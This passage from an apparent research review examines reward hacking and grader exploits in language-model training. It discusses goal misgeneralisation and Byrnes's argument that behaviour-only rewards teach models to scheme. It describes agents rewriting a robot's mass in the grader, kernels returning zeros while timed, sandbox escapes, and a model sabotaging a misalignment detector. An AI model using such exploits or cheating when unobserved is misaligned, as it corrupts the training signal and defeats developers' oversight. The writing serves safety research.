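Stricter graders can also reject valid solutions. Zeng, Liu and Lin try to avoid this by basing each task's instructions and tests on the same published standard or existing program, and by having experts compare the instructions with the tests in two rounds of review. They acknowledge that some graders may still reject valid work. Zarov and colleagues list 23 environments under a heading that covers both blocked honest programs and results hidden by the grader or an output limit. They now treat most warnings from running programs as information only, and they re-evaluate blocks instead of making them permanent. *IQuest-Q1* describes a milder approach to blocked commands, in which the environment shows the agent what it has blocked so that the agent can continue by legitimate means.

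Failures in the grader are harder to deal with. Scoring each one as zero prevents agents from gaining reward by crashing the grader, but it also gives zeros to some honest attempts. Zarov and colleagues point out that developers can retry or drop a lost session, whereas training treats a false zero as a real result. These zeros also depend on what the model did. If careful solutions take longer to test and sometimes time out, training may discourage them.

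*IQuest-Q1* identifies the cause of a failure before training on it. Errors by the model count against it, faults in the environment don't, and a fault in the grader keeps the attempt out of training. This works only if the diagnosis is right. Suppose a model sometimes crashed the grader when it was about to fail, and the developers mistook the crashes for accidents. The dropped attempts would produce no update, so training would discourage ordinary failures but not crashing the grader. For a similar reason, Zarov and colleagues rejected a design that would have raised an error whenever the grader's sandbox failed. An agent could have avoided a grade by breaking the sandbox.

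### Does sandboxing solve the problem?

The best-supported single measure is running the grader in a separate environment from the agent. This takes few resources, requires no judgement about individual attempts and would have closed most of the exploit routes for four of BenchShield's seven conditions. But the grader must still receive something from the agent, and that can contain an exploit.

Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a program to plan the movements of a two-legged robot. The program also rewrote the grader's description of the robot so that the robot weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement pass. This change happened when the grader ran the submission, not during the agent's attempt.

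Graders that measure speed must run submissions. After separation and repairs, 81.1% of Opus 5's attacks on KernelBench graders succeeded when it had the grader's code. During the repair of one task, the attacking model wrote a kernel that gave correct results while the grader checked them but returned zeros, which are quick to produce, while the grader timed it. When the grader began checking the timed results too, the attacker computed the answer once and reused it, much as Twinkle's eigensolver did.

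Sandboxes can also fail without anyone noticing. Zarov and colleagues asked agents to write a database server in Rust, and one submission started a server written in Python instead. The sandbox that should have prevented this had never worked in that environment, and the grader had been running submissions without it. In a case from Zheng and colleagues, the program that managed the sandbox accepted commands from inside the sandbox without a password, and an agent used this to write to a protected directory. The grader rejected the file, so the agent earned no reward, but no review of the task could have found the route because the program did not appear in the task's files.

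Better sandboxes could have prevented all three of these exploits by starting properly, keeping the management program out of reach, and running the robot program apart from the simulator. They wouldn't stop the WebAssembly interpreter that prints "error" for everything, because that program reads nothing secret and interferes with nothing. Even in a perfect sandbox, it would get 75% of the best honest score.

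### Letting a model appeal

A model given an impossible task has no honest way to earn reward, even if the grader is perfect. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. One speculative proposal is to let an agent appeal instead of cheating, on the grounds that the task is impossible or the grader is faulty. The agent would have to supply easily checked evidence, such as proof that a required file is missing, or ask a precise question about an ambiguous instruction. An automatic reviewer would decide the clear cases and pass the others to more capable reviewers, with a person as the final reviewer. If an appeal succeeded, the developers would reset the attempt.

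The difficulty is the incentive this creates. If appeals earn reward or help an agent avoid a bad score, agents will also appeal against tasks that are merely hard. The proposal therefore requires the agent to state the probability $p$ that its appeal will succeed, and gives it a penalty of $(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is called the Brier score. If the true chance of success is $q$, the average penalty is

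$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The agent can reduce only the last term, and it does best by stating its honest estimate, $p = q$. Its expected penalty is then still $q(1-q)$, which is about 0.01 if it is 99% sure and 0.25 if the chances are even. An agent that says nothing gets no penalty, so it has a reason to stay silent when it is unsure, and those may be the cases the developers most need to hear about.

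To correct this, developers could force an agent to appeal at random moments and penalise it if it gives a high probability but hadn't appealed on its own. They could also include tasks they know are impossible and penalise the agent for not appealing, though a model might learn to recognise these tasks and appeal only on them.

Appeals give the agent another way to influence its reward. An agent that can delete files could remove one that the task needs and then report it missing. The reviewer would have to compare the evidence with a record of the environment from before the attempt.

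### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. The burden is on the developer to show that the run is safe.

For a grader, the case could state which of BenchShield's conditions the developers have checked, which parts of the machine they trust, and how well the grader withstood attacks. The conclusion would depend heavily on whether the attacker had the grader's code. Opus 5's success rate against the repaired graders was 12.1% without the code and 63.1% with it. A developer who relied on the lower figure would also have to show that the model couldn't obtain the code, or work out what it contained, at any point during training.

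A case written before training starts would also miss some flaws. Zarov and colleagues first found many kinds of exploit in their model's attempts, not through code review. If developers must renew the case during training to continue the run, they can use this evidence, but they should decide beforehand which discoveries would stop the run. Otherwise a run could continue through hundreds of fixes, with the developers arguing each time that they had fixed every known flaw.

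## Whether a correct reward would be enough

Suppose every attempt in a training run is scored correctly, so that only intended behaviour earns reward. The argument from correct code still has to assume that a model trained this way is safe. That assumption failed years ago in a simple video game, and it has failed in other ways in recent experiments with language models.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

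The agent that learned to go to the end of the level instead of to the coin was playing CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The layout changed from level to level, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route.

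When the coin appeared in random places, the agent still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over but its goal was wrong.

The reward was correct. The code did what it was meant to do (definition A), every training attempt got the right score (B), and the same program would also have scored the new levels correctly, giving 10 for the coin and nothing for running past it (C). So even a reward that satisfies C doesn't guarantee good behaviour from a model that has stopped learning.

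A reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level would have given the same training scores, and so the same finished agent. The scores therefore do not show which goal the developers wanted, and the outcome depends on which one the algorithm learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour goals that use simpler features or are met more often. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained it where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

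More varied training helps. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in new levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level when the training coins were placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent learned the right goal even though every coin it was rewarded for was at the right-hand end. That agent kept learning in the test levels, where it received no information about reward.

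All these remedies change what the agent experiences, not the reward. They also require levels in which the two goals lead to different behavior. Such levels are easy to make if the developers already suspect that the agent is heading for the wall, but developers of a sorting model would have to think of everything else that sorting correctly might have taught it.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on its original reward, whereas a model that exploits its grader scores well. Developers who keep scoring the model after release with a grader that satisfies C will therefore see a failure caused by a misgeneralised goal, though only after it has happened.

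### Training on honest answers alone

The CoinRun agent failed on levels unlike those it had trained on. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025), a model trained only on honest answers cheated on the same kind of problem it had trained on.

Each of their coding problems came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by handling the wrong one as a special case, which they counted as a hack. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) telling it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, because otherwise it wouldn't be rewarded. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time.

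They generated ten answers to each problem, used a language model to filter out hacks, and then checked the remaining answers by hand, catching two or three hacks the model had missed. This left 146 honest answers. They then trained GPT-4o-mini to reproduce these answers without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking.

On new problems from the same collection, the model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. A second model, trained with the system prompt left in place, hacked less. Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on their honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. This comparison is limited because the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so the model could have learned to hack only when told to.

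The likely explanation is that the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the training reinforced both. In one problem, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly gave the answer for 10, 20 and 0 as 20. The model noticed the mistake, considered adding a condition just to pass the test, and then wrote a correct function. The function was correctly labelled, but training on the whole text also taught the model to consider getting round tests, even when it was no longer instructed to do so.

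One reader asked to see random samples, since the result would be only slightly surprising if all the reasoning looked this suspicious. Azarbal and colleagues drew ten answers and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. They then had a language model review the full set. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports in an appendix that 50% of the reasoning mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. The objection is partly right, because the data contained no hacks but a lot of reasoning about tests. Azarbal and colleagues accept this and explain the result the same way. They were surprised that the reasoning could outweigh an honest final answer in every example.

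The authors also considered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. This works best between copies of the same model, so they trained three other OpenAI models on the same answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot before training. But all three hacked more than they did when trained with the system prompt left in, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. A more direct test would be to delete the reasoning and train on the programs alone. Several readers suggested this, and the authors agreed it would be valuable.

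This experiment counts against B, at least if developers judge an attempt by its answer. Every answer in the training data deserved its approval, but the model still became more inclined to cheat. D requires good reasons as well as good behaviour, and some of the 146 answers would not have met that requirement.

It is less certain how far the result extends. The experiments trained the model to imitate selected answers and used no reinforcement learning. The effect appeared in one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Developers also wouldn't normally encourage cheating and then hide the encouragement, and Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The follow-up *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* shows that swapping prompts can also reduce misbehaviour. If the prompt used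 to generate answers encourages misbehaviour less than the prompt used for the training update, models learn less misbehaviour from the same flawed reward.

### Removing the hacks or removing the opportunity

A 2025 paper from Anthropic and Redwood Research, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues, studies a more realistic case, using some of the coding environments in which Anthropic trains its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the paper's abstract and summarises its main results in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*.

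The researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text. They taught it ways to cheat, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. One trick was to end the program before the tests ran. Another was to return an object that compares as equal to anything, as o3 did in METR's evaluation. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in environments where these tricks worked.

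The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that had never earned reward. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misalignment. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

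The researchers tried removing examples of cheating from the training data, which did not help, according to Mowshowitz. Making sure that no cheat would work in the environment did help. When cheating worked only about half the time, the effect was about half as large.

A filter corrects the scores so that no cheating attempt the developers know about receives an undeserved reward, which brings the training record close to B. But the environment still accepts the cheats, so C remains false, and the model can go on producing them and thinking about them. The attempts that survive the filter come from the same model, and Mowshowitz's explanation is that they contain enough other evidence to reproduce the effect, which the 146 honest answers also suggest. A secure environment changes the model's experience as well as its scores, because any cheat it tries fails.

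The contrast is tentative because Mowshowitz gives the filtering result in two sentences and doesn't say when the researchers removed the examples. If they filtered the output of a model that had already learned to cheat, the result resembles that of Azarbal and colleagues. If they filtered from the start of reinforcement learning, the result is harder to reconcile with the LeetCode experiment, in which similar filtering prevented nearly all the hacking. But that experiment measured only hacking, not the wider misconduct that Anthropic looked for.

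Other researchers have supported the finding about environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the spread from hacking to misalignment with an open-source environment. When the model learned about the hacks from its prompt, training in robust environments reduced the misalignment.

How far misalignment spreads from reward hacking varies widely between models. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's design with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They compared each trained model with one that had the same training but no working hacks. In the runs where models knew the hacks only from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, and their overall misalignment scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. One test, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of this, with rates between 15% and 65%. The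 two GPT-OSS models never learned to hack in this setting. In another setting, GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack, and its misalignment score fell.

Two of their results also suggest that a secure environment may not be enough, because misalignment rose without any hack being rewarded. The smaller Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even when no hack worked. In two of the four models, misalignment rose after training on the documents alone, before the models received any reward.

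Anthropic's most surprising remedy, inoculation prompting, leaves the incorrect reward in place. The developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but most of the other misconduct disappears. *Shallow Beliefs* found that this worked in its environment too. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on what the rewarded behaviour means in context, which a score doesn't record. The remedy is limited, as Oliver Habryka pointed out in a discussion that Mowshowitz quotes, because developers can't tell a model that cheating is fine on tasks where it would do serious damage.

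### Byrnes's case against rewards that see only behaviour

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that rewards that depend only on a model's visible actions and the state of the world will eventually fail, however carefully developers design them. Nearly every reward in use is "behaviorist" in this sense, including unit tests and learned models of human preference. By "scheming", he means that an AI pretends to be cooperative while it looks for chances to do something very harmful.

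Byrnes starts from the fact that a penalty for lying and a penalty for being caught lying look the same from outside. No overseer catches every lie, so breaking the rules is sometimes rewarded. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently, but it always reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them". Byrnes expects the second motive to dominate over time.

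Suppose cheating gains 1 if nobody notices and costs 10 if somebody does, and that the overseers miss 5% of opportunities.

| Strategy | Average gain per opportunity |
|---|---|
| Always cheat | $0.05 \times 1 - 0.95 \times 10 = -9.45$ |
| Never cheat | 0 |
| Cheat only when nobody will notice | $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ |

Raising the penalty to 100 makes the first strategy far worse but doesn't affect the third. Better monitoring shrinks the third strategy's advantage, which disappears only if the overseers miss nothing. A model that can't tell when it is being watched has to choose between the first two strategies, and the honest one is much better.

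Developers could try to exploit that uncertainty with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doesn't think they change a model's goals. A prisoner who is repeatedly caught trying to escape learns which escapes fail, but he will still leave during a riot if the guards are gone and the gate is open. Byrnes expects very capable AIs to be able to tell real opportunities from traps.

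Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than the same rule with an exception, so training should prefer it. Byrnes answers that reinforcement learning already copes with exceptions. For example, a program can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. Simplicity might decide between two rules that earned the model equal reward, but not if undetected cheating has earned it more.

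There is some evidence that undetected cheating can generalise in this way. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models trained to cheat on tasks with no oversight. Their success rate on tasks where cheating required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and had similar structures, and the training deliberately rewarded cheating.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with a future kind of AI that learns as the brain does, and he thinks his argument applies to language models only if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning. He also admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since training often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have scored better on the new levels if it had learned to seek the coin. Turner's view that reward shapes habits without becoming the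 goal makes it even more plausible that a model would never cheat, because it may never have learned to.

A reader suggested instead that developers could begin with an honest human overseer and use each trustworthy AI to help oversee the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid reply to what he had written and revised the passage, though he rejects the plan for other reasons. In the revision, he concedes that AI assistants might stop a model from moving far towards scheming. But they would still miss something, and he thinks that is enough to teach the model to avoid being caught.

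The argument counts against relying on a nearly correct reward, but it doesn't refute C, because a reward that satisfied C exactly would never reinforce undetected cheating. Byrnes thinks a nearly correct reward is the best possible for a grader that sees only behaviour. If he is right, improving such a grader makes misbehaviour rarer in training while teaching the model to be more selective about when it misbehaves.

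### Could a grader reward good reasons?

The obvious response to both Byrnes and the perfect-labels experiment is to aim for D and reward a model for its reasons as well as its actions. Byrnes thinks human social instincts do something like this by responding to what a person is thinking, but he acknowledges that he hasn't explained exactly why his argument doesn't apply to such rewards. Rewards that depend on a model's internal state can also make the problem harder, and he gives curiosity as an example.

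Developers would need a way to find out what the reasons are. The easiest evidence to use is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This would have helped with the 146 honest answers, where the hints of cheating were easy to see, but it would have misled developers in some of the runs by Golechha and colleagues, who sometimes added a standard penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. With the penalty, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model still learned to hack, but it more often wrote reasoning about honestly solving the problem. A grader that read this reasoning would have approved of the hack. Nobody had trained the model to hide anything, so leaving written reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it honest.

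Grading each step of the reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where someone can check a step on its own. That evidence doesn't show that the method would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task, in which every step may look reasonable.

Looking inside the model can also mislead. The CoinRun agent had both a policy and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was beside the end wall, and a coin on the screen did not noticeably change them. Someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It kept moving right past the wall in all 114 trials,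 so the policy had a different goal from the one the critic's estimates suggested.

*Shallow Beliefs* describes a similar problem in language models. Researchers used invented documents to implant a belief meant to stop reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment. The models' behaviour in tests suggested that they had acquired the belief, but hacking still made them more misaligned.

If the verdict of a grader that scores reasons enters the update, training strengthens whatever reasoning the grader approves of, including reasoning that has nothing to do with why the model acted. So although D is the only one of the four definitions that would exclude both the CoinRun agent and the suspicious answers among the 146, developers have the least reliable evidence about whether it is met. The permeable wall was more informative than the critic because it was a new situation in which two possible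 goals led to different behaviour, and because the agent's reward did not depend on what the experimenters concluded.
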